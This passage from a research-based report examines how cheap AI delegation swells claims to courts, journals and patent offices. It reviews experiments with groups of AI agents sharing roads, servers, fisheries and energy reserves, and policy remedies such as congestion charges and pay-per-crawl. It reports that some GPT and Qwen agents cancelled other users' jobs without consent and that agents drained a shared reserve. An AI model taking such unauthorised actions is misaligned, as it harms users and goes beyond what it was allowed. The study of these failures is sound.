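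Publishers met the same problem early. Shah and Levy recall that the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a time in February 2023, after AI-written stories raised the number to five times its usual level. Naito collects more recent figures from science and patents:

- Researchers who adopted language models posted between 24% and 89% more preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The increase varied with their field and background.
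- In 2025 the computer-science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped taking review and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. In 2026 the server limited each person to two submissions a month.
- About one in 20 papers that two major computing conferences accepted in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.
- Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November.

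Some of the growth in preprints might have happened without AI, since the researchers who adopt it may be ambitious ones who were about to publish more anyway. The jump in patents is so sudden that a few companies filing in bulk seem a more likely cause than thousands of inventors starting to use AI in the same month. The invented references are the clearest sign of strain, because they show that reviewers approved papers without checking all the sources. Reviewers also delegate to AI, which wrote an estimated 21% of the reviews for one large machine-learning conference in 2026.

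These institutions can turn submissions away, as *Clarkesworld* did. Courts and benefit offices usually have to answer every request, and some can't easily hire more staff. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones an overload by only 2.6 years. He assumes the 30% growth rate, however, and growth may slow once most people who want to use AI are using it.

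### Overdue claims or weak ones

Some of the extra requests probably come from people who are finally claiming what they are owed. Sell cites a report on access to social rights, which found that about a third of completed suits against German job centres in 2025 led to at least a partial correction of the decision, as did between a quarter and a third of objections. Legal help is also hard to find, so an AI system may be the only help a poor person can get. According to a question in the Bundestag, there were only 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. A welfare campaigner quoted by Sell says lawyers earn just €42 from the state for advising a poor client.

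The average success rate can't show whether the added claims are good ones. What matters is how many of the added claims succeed:

success rate of added claims = (new successes − old successes) ÷ (new claims − old claims)

Suppose a third of the suits in a court used to succeed. If the number of suits rises by 19% and every added suit fails, the overall success rate falls only from 33% to 28%. A small change in the overall rate can therefore hide whether the added suits are as good as the old ones or all hopeless. Urgent proceedings would show the difference more clearly, because their number has more than doubled. If a third of them used to succeed and all the added ones failed, the rate would fall to 15%.

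Shah and Levy's figures allow a rough calculation for the United States. They cover self-represented cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI, per quarter | Mid-2025, per quarter | Share of the added cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | about 390 | over 900 | about 25% |
| Dismissal by a judge | about 1,200 | over 2,500 | about 65% |
| All cases | about 2,000 | over 4,000 | 100% |

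About 20% of the older cases ended in a settlement and 60% in a dismissal, so the added cases did about as well. This is evidence against the idea that AI has mostly produced hopeless suits, but it isn't strong evidence that the outcomes were just. A company may settle a weak claim because fighting it costs more, and the records don't show how much anyone received. Outright wins remain under 1%. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people have gained more access to justice.

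Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. He used sentence length and vocabulary to identify complaints that AI had probably written, and compared them with others filed after ChatGPT came out. The suspected AI complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Their cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. Of the suspected AI complaints, 79.4% came from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, compared with 70.2% of the others, which suggests that the surge doesn't come only from a few people who sue constantly.

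The two US studies are compatible. Fewer than a fifth of the complaints in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were suspected of being written with AI, so their higher dismissal rate would raise the overall rate by only about one percentage point. His method also selects people who left the AI's style intact, and they may have taken less care over the substance too. Someone who used AI to understand the law but wrote the complaint in their own words would be counted as not having used AI.

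German data are less complete. Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports that new cases in Saxony's social courts rose 8.2% in 2025 and that claimants won 21.2% of the suits judges decided that year, down from 23.4% in 2024. The added cases alone can't explain the whole drop, because even if every one had failed, the rate would have fallen only to about 21.6%. The rate had already been falling since 2022, and many of the 2025 judgments concerned suits from earlier years. The win rate also leaves out 1,403 suits in which the authorities gave in before a judgment.

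Courts and agencies could do much to settle whether the surge in claims is unmet need or waste by publishing the outcomes of claims, including settlements and concessions, by filing month. They would also need to know which claimants used AI, perhaps from an anonymous survey, and how much staff time each claim took. The surge is mostly unmet need if claims written with AI succeed as often as others, and mostly waste if they rarely succeed and take longer to read. Even then, some of the failed claims could be valid ones that the AI argued badly.

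Valid claims also take up a judge's time, so a surge can overload a court even if every claimant is right. In that case, the remedy may be for the office that made the decisions to make fewer mistakes. The report Sell cites found that mistakes or omissions by the job centres were decisive in 51% of successful objections. Since a quarter to a third of objections succeed, the job centres could have prevented roughly 13% to 17% of all objections by deciding correctly the first time.

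## Experiments with groups of AI agents that share a resource

Researchers can rerun a simulation of a group of AI agents many times, changing one thing at a time, whereas a court can't rerun a year without AI to see how many claims would have arrived anyway. These simulations mainly use two settings.

In the first, a resource has a fixed capacity and each agent repeatedly chooses whether to use it. The classic version is the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is packed. The group does well only if some go and others stay home, although they all face the same choice.

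In the second setting, the resource regrows unless the agents take too much. A widely used example is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which the resource may be a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and all the agents take their catch at once. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100, but it collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can take 10 units each per round, for a total of 600 units over 12 rounds. If they empty the lake in the first round, they get only 100.

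### Why copies of one model can overload a resource

When many people decide separately, their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 100 people each use a service half the time, and it can handle 60 at once. If they decide independently, about 50 turn up, give or take 5, and the service overloads about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that they all delegate the decision to copies of one AI model, which receive the same information and make the same choice. Average use is still 50, but either all 100 people turn up or nobody does, so the service overloads half the time and stands idle the other half.

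Between these extremes, the typical variation in the number of users is

standard deviation = √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*])

where *N* is the number of agents, *p* is the chance that each one uses the service, and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation in the example rises from 5 to 16.5, and the service overloads about a quarter of the time.

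Copies of one model can be much more alike than that. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents that used the same model tended to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.68. Ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents that used different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

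In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four agents decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. Each group had to get participation as close as possible to one third. Agents using GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to base their choice on an identification number in their instructions, taking part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own random number, the groups did about as well as if they had chosen independently at random. When all four agents had the same number, they made the same choice in 91% of GPT groups and 88% of Gemini groups, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently lowered these figures only to 61% and 69%.

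Separate identifiers don't always solve the problem. Some common types begin with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. When agents had identifiers like these, over 90% of them took part instead of a third. Agents that respond to the same event, such as tickets going on sale, could get similar identifiers.

### Crowding onto one road

The same team tested how agents respond to a traffic forecast. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. Travel time rose from 20 minutes on an empty road to 100 minutes if everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The team told each agent to consider how others might react to the same information.

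When a daily message named the road that had been quieter the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents chose the road that had been busier, apparently because each expected the rest to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Agents rarely switched, even when the researchers extended the test to 100 days.

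People who received the warning split almost evenly and averaged about 62 minutes, roughly what coin flips would give. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, whereas 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size almost always avoided it. The researchers then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all with the warning:

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
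|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 minutes | – |
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 20 | – | 96 minutes |

People learned to take the road the agents avoided. If users bear their agents' delays, the people who delegate lose out in the mixed groups.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, the average trip with the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. The request to think about other drivers may also have encouraged agents to try to outguess one another.

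### Leaving capacity idle

When copies of an AI agent all choose the same one of two options, the other goes unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured this underuse with 16 agents and two simulated servers. Each agent was told to finish its own job before a deadline. One server failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down.

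In the main test, nine agents each had one last chance to submit a job. The recovered server could handle six jobs and the other server two, so eight of the nine could be finished. Every agent saw a record that the recovered server had just completed a job. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent then chose that server, so about six jobs were finished and the other server stood idle. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose the smaller server and finished about five jobs. The record was correct and each agent had good reason to use it, but an agent that knew the other eight were choosing the recovered server could have been certain to succeed by choosing the other one.

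The agents' similar choices did no harm when there was spare capacity. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had a second chance to submit, every job that could be finished was finished.

### Scarcity and more capable models

Some researchers argue that more capable agents can make overload worse. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran the El Farol game with three or four agents told to score as many points as possible. With four agents and a capacity of two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% for smaller ones. If each agent decided by coin flip, demand would exceed capacity in 31% of rounds.

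Similar reasoning can't be the only cause, because agents using larger models also asked too often. At least three of them made a request in 72.5% of rounds, so the average number of requests exceeded the capacity of two. Personality instructions also had a large effect. In groups of three with a capacity of one, agents described as optimists overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds and cautious ones in 25%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that such differences between runs may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models.

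In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents with very small language models, of the kind that might run on an offline device. Each model predicted the next number in a series of past demand figures, and a program turned its prediction into a probability of using the resource. When the agents had different models and could learn from results, they overloaded a scarce resource more often than a baseline of independent coin flips, but they did better than the baseline when capacity exceeded about half the number of agents. At a capacity of one, agents that could also form groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, whereas the coin flips would do so in about 26%.

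The experiment favours random choices weighted to match the capacity. It doesn't support Johnson's suggestion that a city with few charging stations should give its electric cars identical, cheap software. Johnson calls the baseline "identical" models, but it uses coins weighted to match the capacity, which the agents didn't know, and assumes that agents choose independently. Identical models that learned from results did worst of all under scarcity.

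### Draining a reserve that regrows

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested the second setting with groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent managed one user's electricity, with spare power by day and a shortage at night, and could draw on a shared reserve. It was told to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasted. It was also told that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but it wasn't asked to preserve the reserve.

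Together, the four agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve. The reserve lasted when it could regrow by at least that much each day. In the scarcest main setting, it could regrow by at most 9.2 kWh a day, and the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between the 14th and 20th of 24 rounds. The reserve would have stayed roughly steady if the agents had together gone without about 1.8 kWh a night, less than 5% of their total demand.

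Over the whole run, the electricity grid had to supply only 2–4% of night-time demand in place of the reserve, not counting anything the agents switched off. The shortage would have continued in a longer run because an empty reserve doesn't refill by itself.

Selfish instructions alone don't explain the result, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate. More reasoning reduced the shortfall in the reserve by more than three-quarters for Gemini, but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

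The original GovSim study had similar results with older models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of those models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to work out the long-term effects of taking too much.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used more realistic tasks. In some runs each user had their own agent, and the agents could send one another messages. In others, a single agent handled everybody's requests. Across 77 scenarios with up to five models, the single agent usually did better. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

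| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release with a deadline | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

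In a fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 people placed a shared food order or booked a trip. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although runs where this happened usually finished more valuable work. In the group bookings, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered without having read it.

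The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having one decision-maker, because the single agent also had all the information in one place. When patients at the clinic gave all the relevant facts in one call, the gap nearly disappeared for three of the five models. It remained for Claude Opus 5, whose agents often had the facts but booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

### What helped

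Agents that chose alike needed a way to make different choices. In the server test, giving each GPT-6.1 Sol agent a different random number raised the number of finished jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 out of a possible 8, even though the agents weren't told what the numbers were for. Giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't use the numbers until the instructions included a rule for choosing a server with them. Agents choosing independently with the best fixed odds would finish 7.4 jobs on average, because chance sometimes sends too many of them to one server. Reliably finishing all eight would require something more, such as assigned roles. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI but didn't test one.

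Giving agents different messages can also spread them out. In the road experiment, the average trip in groups of 20 agents took 95 minutes when every agent received the warning and 71 minutes when every agent saw only the previous day's travel times. The average was 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the other fifteen saw the travel times.

The groups of four that had to keep participation near one third all tried to reduce the same group loss, but agents with the same number still acted together. A shared goal helped more when one agent was responsible for pursuing it. In the computing-budget test, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader told to maximise the total value of finished work. Every version with a leader beat the leaderless teams, and leaders told to rank jobs by value also beat the single agent when there were four or eight users.

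Simple procedures fixed some of the other failures. At the clinic, Claude Opus 5's success rose from 71% to 95% after researchers told agents to find urgent patients a same-day appointment and book it before ending the call, and gave them a rule about acting on information from relatives. When researchers reran group orders that had failed, 73% succeeded with a check that forced the agent to read its messages before paying, compared with 46% without it.

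Using models from several companies may help less than expected. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models agreed on more than 90% of choices when they saw the same identifier, although the researchers didn't test mixed groups. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, suggests that the forces that make AI agents good at coordinating also make a system fragile when the agents must act differently from one another.

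### How far the results carry over

Most of these groups had between 3 and 50 agents, while millions of people may use the same model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies as computer programs, which made it possible to run groups of up to 256. They instructed the models either to benefit the group or to act selfishly. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever choice of model and instructions earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. One likely reason is that an agent that takes too much bears a smaller share of the damage in a larger group. The failures could therefore get worse as more people use agents, at least where users can see whose agent earns more.

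The payoffs are artificial too. In the El Farol games, an agent loses as much by staying away when there is room as by joining an overload. In practice, a crashed server usually does more harm than an idle one, so the overload rates don't measure real losses. The harm from relying on one adviser also has theoretical limits. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a market like hiring, in which employers may all use the same ranking of candidates. They proved that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good for society as the one that results. Up to half the possible benefit could still be lost, and the proof applies to matching rather than to crowded services.

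Results can also change with small details of presentation. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they saw histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when the benefit of moving together was set higher. An operator can't assume that a message that worked with one model will work with another.

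Prices can spread demand, but most of the experiments don't include them. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 haulage companies for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one company. It couldn't serve them all, so its price rose and some agents turned to cheaper companies that had no ratings yet. Showing each company's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the customers' net gains. Mixing models from three developers had no clear effect. The result depends on a pricing rule that the researchers wrote, so it may not apply to the many roads and websites that charge nothing for access.

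Most also lack institutions through which agents could agree on limits. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write rules as short programs and vote on them. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. This was an extreme test, since in the hardest version the fishery couldn't support all five. Agents might agree more easily on a modest limit that all of them could accept.

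The researchers fixed the number of agents and their basic needs, which is the most important omission for rebound effects. The experiments show how well agents share a given load, but they don't measure induced demand, meaning how much more work people would delegate as it became cheaper. Growth in demand would matter because the groups generally coped when capacity was plentiful and failed when it was scarce. The energy reserve lasted when demand equalled its maximum regrowth but began to run down when demand was 10% higher. Cheap delegation could push a service past such a point even if each agent behaved as before.

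## Charges, caps and friction as ways to limit the total

A service close to its limit can charge for requests, cap them, make them harder to send, or expand its capacity. These measures differ in which uses they stop, whom they burden, and how easily an AI agent can get around them.

| Measure | What it tends to stop | Who bears the cost | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per use | Uses worth less than the charge to the payer | Users, though the money can pay for something useful | Hide who is asking, or use whatever is still free |
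| Computational puzzle | Huge numbers of nearly worthless requests | Everyone, in electricity and waiting | Use faster computers |
| Cap per person | Everything above the cap, valuable or not | People with many good requests | Use other identities, or make each request longer |
| Form or test | Requests from people without a capable agent | The same people | Complete it |
| In-person step | Requests worth less than the journey and the wait | Mostly people with little time, money or mobility | None, but its user can pay someone to go |

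### Charging cars for time and distance

Parking fees discourage many people from driving into city centres, but a self-driving car can avoid them by going home or by cruising until its owner needs it. Millard-Ball therefore proposes charging cars both by the hour for occupying public streets, whether parked or moving, and by the distance they drive.

If a charge is based only on distance, slow driving costs little per hour. At 15 cents a mile, a car cruising at 14 km/h costs $1.30 an hour, while one crawling at 2 km/h costs 19 cents, which adds to the incentive to send cars into traffic jams. Charging only for time hardly affects fast trips. A five-kilometre detour home at 40 km/h takes seven and a half minutes, so even $3.52 an hour adds only 44 cents.

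Millard-Ball estimates that it would take a charge of $3.52 an hour to stop cars from cruising. If a garage costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, that charge makes them equally expensive. He calls this a first approximation because the best charge also depends on how much harm the cars do. The $0.48 is the cost once cruising cars have slowed one another to 2 km/h. At today's speeds cruising costs $1.98 an hour, so a city that acted before the jams formed could deter it with a charge of about $2 an hour.

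Bahrami, Vignon and colleagues (2021), in *Parking Management of Automated Vehicles in Downtown Areas*, modelled automated cars that choose the cheapest of four options: parking downtown, parking on the outskirts, going home or cruising. The same city can end up with very different amounts of congestion, because heavy cruising slows traffic, which makes cruising cheaper. A time-based charge can prevent the congested outcome, but changing parking prices or adding spaces may not work without one.

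Millard-Ball also considers a ban on cruising. Los Angeles has banned drivers on certain streets from passing the same point more than once in a given period, but self-driving cars could evade such a ban by following more complicated routes, and police couldn't easily tell cruising from an errand. Free parking on the edge of the centre would make car trips cheaper and so encourage more of them. A surcharge on empty cars looks more promising, although in a model cited by Bahrami and colleagues it makes people worse off overall because self-driving cars compete with other drivers for central parking spaces.

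### New York's congestion charge

New York has used a simpler charge since 5 January 2025. Most car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, and a quarter of that at night. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) compared Google Maps speeds with those predicted from trends in other large US cities. They estimate that the charge made traffic in the zone 11% faster.

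The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterwards, probably because some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster. Such drivers can use up the whole gain from a new highway lane, but in New York they still have to pay $9, so part of the gain has lasted.

MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the authority that runs the charge, reports that 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and that driving inside it fell by 7.1%. The charge raised over $550 million for public transport after costs. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds that weekday entries in spring and summer 2026 were another 3.4% lower than in the same months of 2025.

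The effect on speed looks smaller in simple comparisons over time. By the MTA's figures, weekday traffic in the zone was only 4% faster than in 2024. That is consistent with the 11% estimate if traffic would otherwise have slowed by about 6%. SparkyData notes that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has fallen to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, so the zone is still very congested.

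*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) estimates a far larger fall in traffic, of 40–45%, and a 25% rise on bridges over the East River. Its estimate is less reliable because it compares streets in the zone with Manhattan streets just north of it, which the charge probably affected too.

Most people who stopped driving into the zone seem to have found another way to get there. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* that bus and subway use was about 6% higher than expected without the charge. They also find that total travel in the zone fell by nearly 10%, but Cook and colleagues detect no drop in foot traffic or spending at shops and restaurants.

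The charge also helped some of the most valuable trips. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that emergency response improved. Many drivers benefited without paying, because traffic also sped up outside the zone. The evidence for cleaner air is weaker. The MTA cites a study that found 22% less fine-particle pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues detect no effect. The city's health department also found that the charge made no difference to air quality, according to *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026).

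New York designed its congestion charge for cars with drivers. The owner of a self-driving car would pay the same $9 whether it parked, cruised all day or went home and came back, so the charge would not influence what the owner had it do. Passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars instead pay $0.75 or $1.50 per trip. If robotaxis were charged the same way, there would be no charge for miles driven without passengers. SparkyData reports that entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% in 2026, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%.

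### Charges on empty miles

The Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would have charged robotaxi companies 15 cents for every mile, partly to discourage empty driving. Millard-Ball estimates that an electric car costs about 21 cents a mile to run, so the tax would have made an empty mile about 70% more expensive. The tax would have come to $1.23 on an average Waymo ride in California in the third quarter of 2026, including 59 cents for empty miles.

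The bill also limited fleet size. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised version in November allowed each company 200 cars. Such a limit keeps total driving down but can increase the share done without passengers, as it did for the smaller fleets in Yan and colleagues' simulation. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that a committee voted the bill down on 12 November.

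Abdelhalim proposes a similar mileage fee in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*. He argues that robotaxi fleets are a good place to start because companies already track and report their mileage.

### Charging for web pages

Most websites charge nothing for a visit. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced a system called pay-per-crawl:

1. A crawler requests a page.
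2. The server replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and accepts the price, or gives up.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site's owner.

Crawlers have to sign their requests cryptographically so nobody else can run up charges in their name. Other systems for machine payments, such as x402 from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, don't require the agent to have an account. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the server checks the payment before sending the page. An agent could therefore pay a site its user has never dealt with.

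There is little evidence so far that per-page payments limit traffic. In a mid-2026 review for Cloudflare, Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but these are mostly individual contracts, and they give no revenue figures for pay-per-crawl. Cloudflare also blocks training crawlers by default on sites new to its network. This may matter more than the payment system, because few companies would pay for pages they can take for free.

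Even if every site charged, small prices would do little to reduce delegated lookups. At a tenth of a cent per page, a question that requires an assistant to open seven pages would cost 0.7 cents, which would hardly stop anyone from asking it. Crawling ten million pages for training would cost $10,000. Publishers might earn only a little from lookups, because AI companies can buy a page once and use it to answer many people's questions.

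A crawler can avoid the charge by posing as a person's browser, as xAI's requests do. Google is hard to charge because it uses one crawler for both search and AI. According to Weiss and colleagues, about 88% of the visitors that search engines and other sites send to publishers come from Google. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler until it pays could lose most of those visitors.

### Puzzles paid for in electricity

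A site can also require a visitor's browser to do some computing. The server sends the browser a random string of characters. The browser combines it with one number after another and runs each combination through a standard scrambling formula until the result begins with, say, 20 binary zeros. This takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average, while the server can check the answer with one calculation. Each extra zero doubles the work. The work uses electricity but brings in no money for anyone.

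Naito traces the idea to proposals for making junk email expensive to send. He explains that it fails when a burden light enough for ordinary senders is negligible for someone with more computing power. Suppose a puzzle keeps a phone busy for two seconds at five watts. A crawler solving it for ten million pages would use about 28 kilowatt-hours, costing less than $3 at 10 cents each. It would also need about 5,600 hours of processor time, or roughly $170 at an assumed three cents an hour. Together, these costs are a small fraction of the $10,000 the crawler would pay at a tenth of a cent per page. Every human visitor would also have to wait two seconds.

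Puzzles can still stop software that doesn't attempt them. The AI services that Chen and colleagues tested never loaded the script on the test page, so a puzzle that depends on a script would probably have blocked them. It would have blocked urgent and trivial questions alike, and only until the developers added script support.

### Limits per person

A cap limits volume without favouring people who can pay more. The US National Institutes of Health has limited researchers to six grant applications a year since September 2025, after one of them submitted more than 40 in a single round. The preprint server arXiv has a similar limit of two submissions a month. This limit applies regardless of quality, so someone with three good papers has to hold one back even if someone else submits two poor ones.

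Caps require proof of identity, because people who have used up their allowance could otherwise open another account. Checking identity excludes people without documents and makes it harder to send a request anonymously.

A per-person cap also doesn't limit how many people take part. Most of the US court complaints that Cohen-Sasson suspected of being written with AI came from newcomers. A limit of two suits per person would have stopped few of these complaints, and it would have denied some people a hearing.

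People can also put more into each request. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. According to research Naito cites, when the office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Applications have grown longer for two decades at patent offices that charge for claims but charge little for length.

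Naito proposes scoring submissions on several features. The office would divide each count by the usual number, treat any ratio below 1 as 1, and multiply the results. An application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Submissions with high scores would have to take a more demanding route.

Naito simulated institutions whose workload grows faster than their staff. In the median run, the workload exceeded capacity after five years, whether the institution only added reviewers or limited the number of submissions. With both the limit and the score, it took eight years. If submissions didn't become harder to review, the limit alone kept the workload within capacity for all 30 years of the simulation. But he assumed the growth rates and the strength of the score's effect, and no institution has tried the score.

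### Forms, fees and personal visits

Forms and tests lose their effect as agents improve. Naito notes that software now gets past many tests meant to tell people from machines. Page limits also take little effort to meet now, since a language model can shorten a document in seconds. People without an agent still have to do the work themselves, so those who get through a difficult form are increasingly the people with a good agent, regardless of the merit of their claims.

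Agents can't reduce a fee, and its burden varies greatly with income. A $60 fee costs someone who earns $15 an hour half a day's pay, but someone who earns $200 an hour only 18 minutes' pay. Waiving the fee for people below a low income threshold can protect the poorest, though people just above the threshold still pay in full.

Offices could instead refund the fee when a request succeeds. With a $60 deposit, a claim with a 90% chance of success would cost $6 on average, while one with a 10% chance would cost $54. This would deter weak claims much more than strong ones. But claimants would still need $60 upfront, and the office would have a reason to reject valid claims, because it keeps the deposit when a claim fails.

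Naito examines a requirement to wait in person. The applicant would show identification at an office, wait for at least two hours, and show it again to get a code for one submission. Applications with higher scores would require longer waits. Someone sending 100,000 such applications would have to wait 100,000 times, however good their AI system was.

A company could still pay people to wait. If their time costs $30 an hour and an application is worth $10,000, the wait would have to last over 330 hours to deter it. Even a two-hour wait would be much harder for people with disabilities and those who live far from an office. Naito therefore offers the scheme as proof that such a barrier is possible and doesn't recommend using it.

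### AI on the receiving side

Receivers can also use AI to answer more requests. This works best when software can check the answer and senders aren't competing with one another. A shop can use software to tell any number of agents whether a sofa is in stock, and a benefits office can use it to check an applicant's age and income. In these cases, the extra requests may do little harm.

Such a gain can still run out. Naito calculates that a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones an overload by 11.4 years if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same. To keep up indefinitely, capacity has to grow as fast as the workload. This is difficult when the law requires a person to be responsible for each decision, because that person also has to check the AI's work.

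When senders compete for a fixed number of places, senders and recipients can keep using more AI in response to each other. Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job and all have an agent improve their applications. The employer uses AI to apply a stricter standard, and the agents rewrite the applications to meet it. One person still gets the job, but everyone has used more computing. An automatic filter also lets agents try many versions until one passes.

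Faster service can also attract more requests, just as new highway lanes attract traffic. If an office starts answering letters in a day instead of two months, people will write more letters. That is good if the letters are worth answering, but when requests are free to send, expanding capacity may not shorten the queue for long.

### The case for relying on prices and rules

If the price of each use covers the harm it does to other people, an agent that finds its user the cheapest option will also account for that harm. The agent doesn't need to know how crowded a road is or judge whether its user's trip is worthwhile. New York's charge changed people's behaviour within months without any appeal to their conscience. Agents might respond more consistently than people, since software can compare prices before every action and people often ignore small charges.

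Voluntary restraint may achieve less than a price or rule that applies to all agents, because if some agents held back, others could use the capacity they left free. Duranton and Turner's findings on buses suggest that this happens on highways. Rules can also help where a charge would be unfair. For example, a court could limit the length of filings instead of raising its fees.

This case depends on someone measuring each use and billing the right person. In an article for the Eno Center for Transportation, Abdelhalim estimates that Waymo's cars spent 3.5 million hours between rides in California in 2025. Parking them for that long at typical downtown rates would have cost $17 million to $27 million, but cities have no meter for cars that wait by driving around. Websites likewise can't bill crawlers they can't identify. Courts and benefit offices could measure each request, but they often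 deliberately charge little or nothing so that poor people can use them.

Laws can also take a long time to pass. Cook and colleagues recount that the economist William Vickrey first proposed a charge for Manhattan in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987, and a third failed in the state legislature in 2008. The state approved the present charge in 2019, but it began only in 2025, at $9 instead of the planned $15. By comparison, Waymo's rides in California doubled about every five months until the end of 2025.

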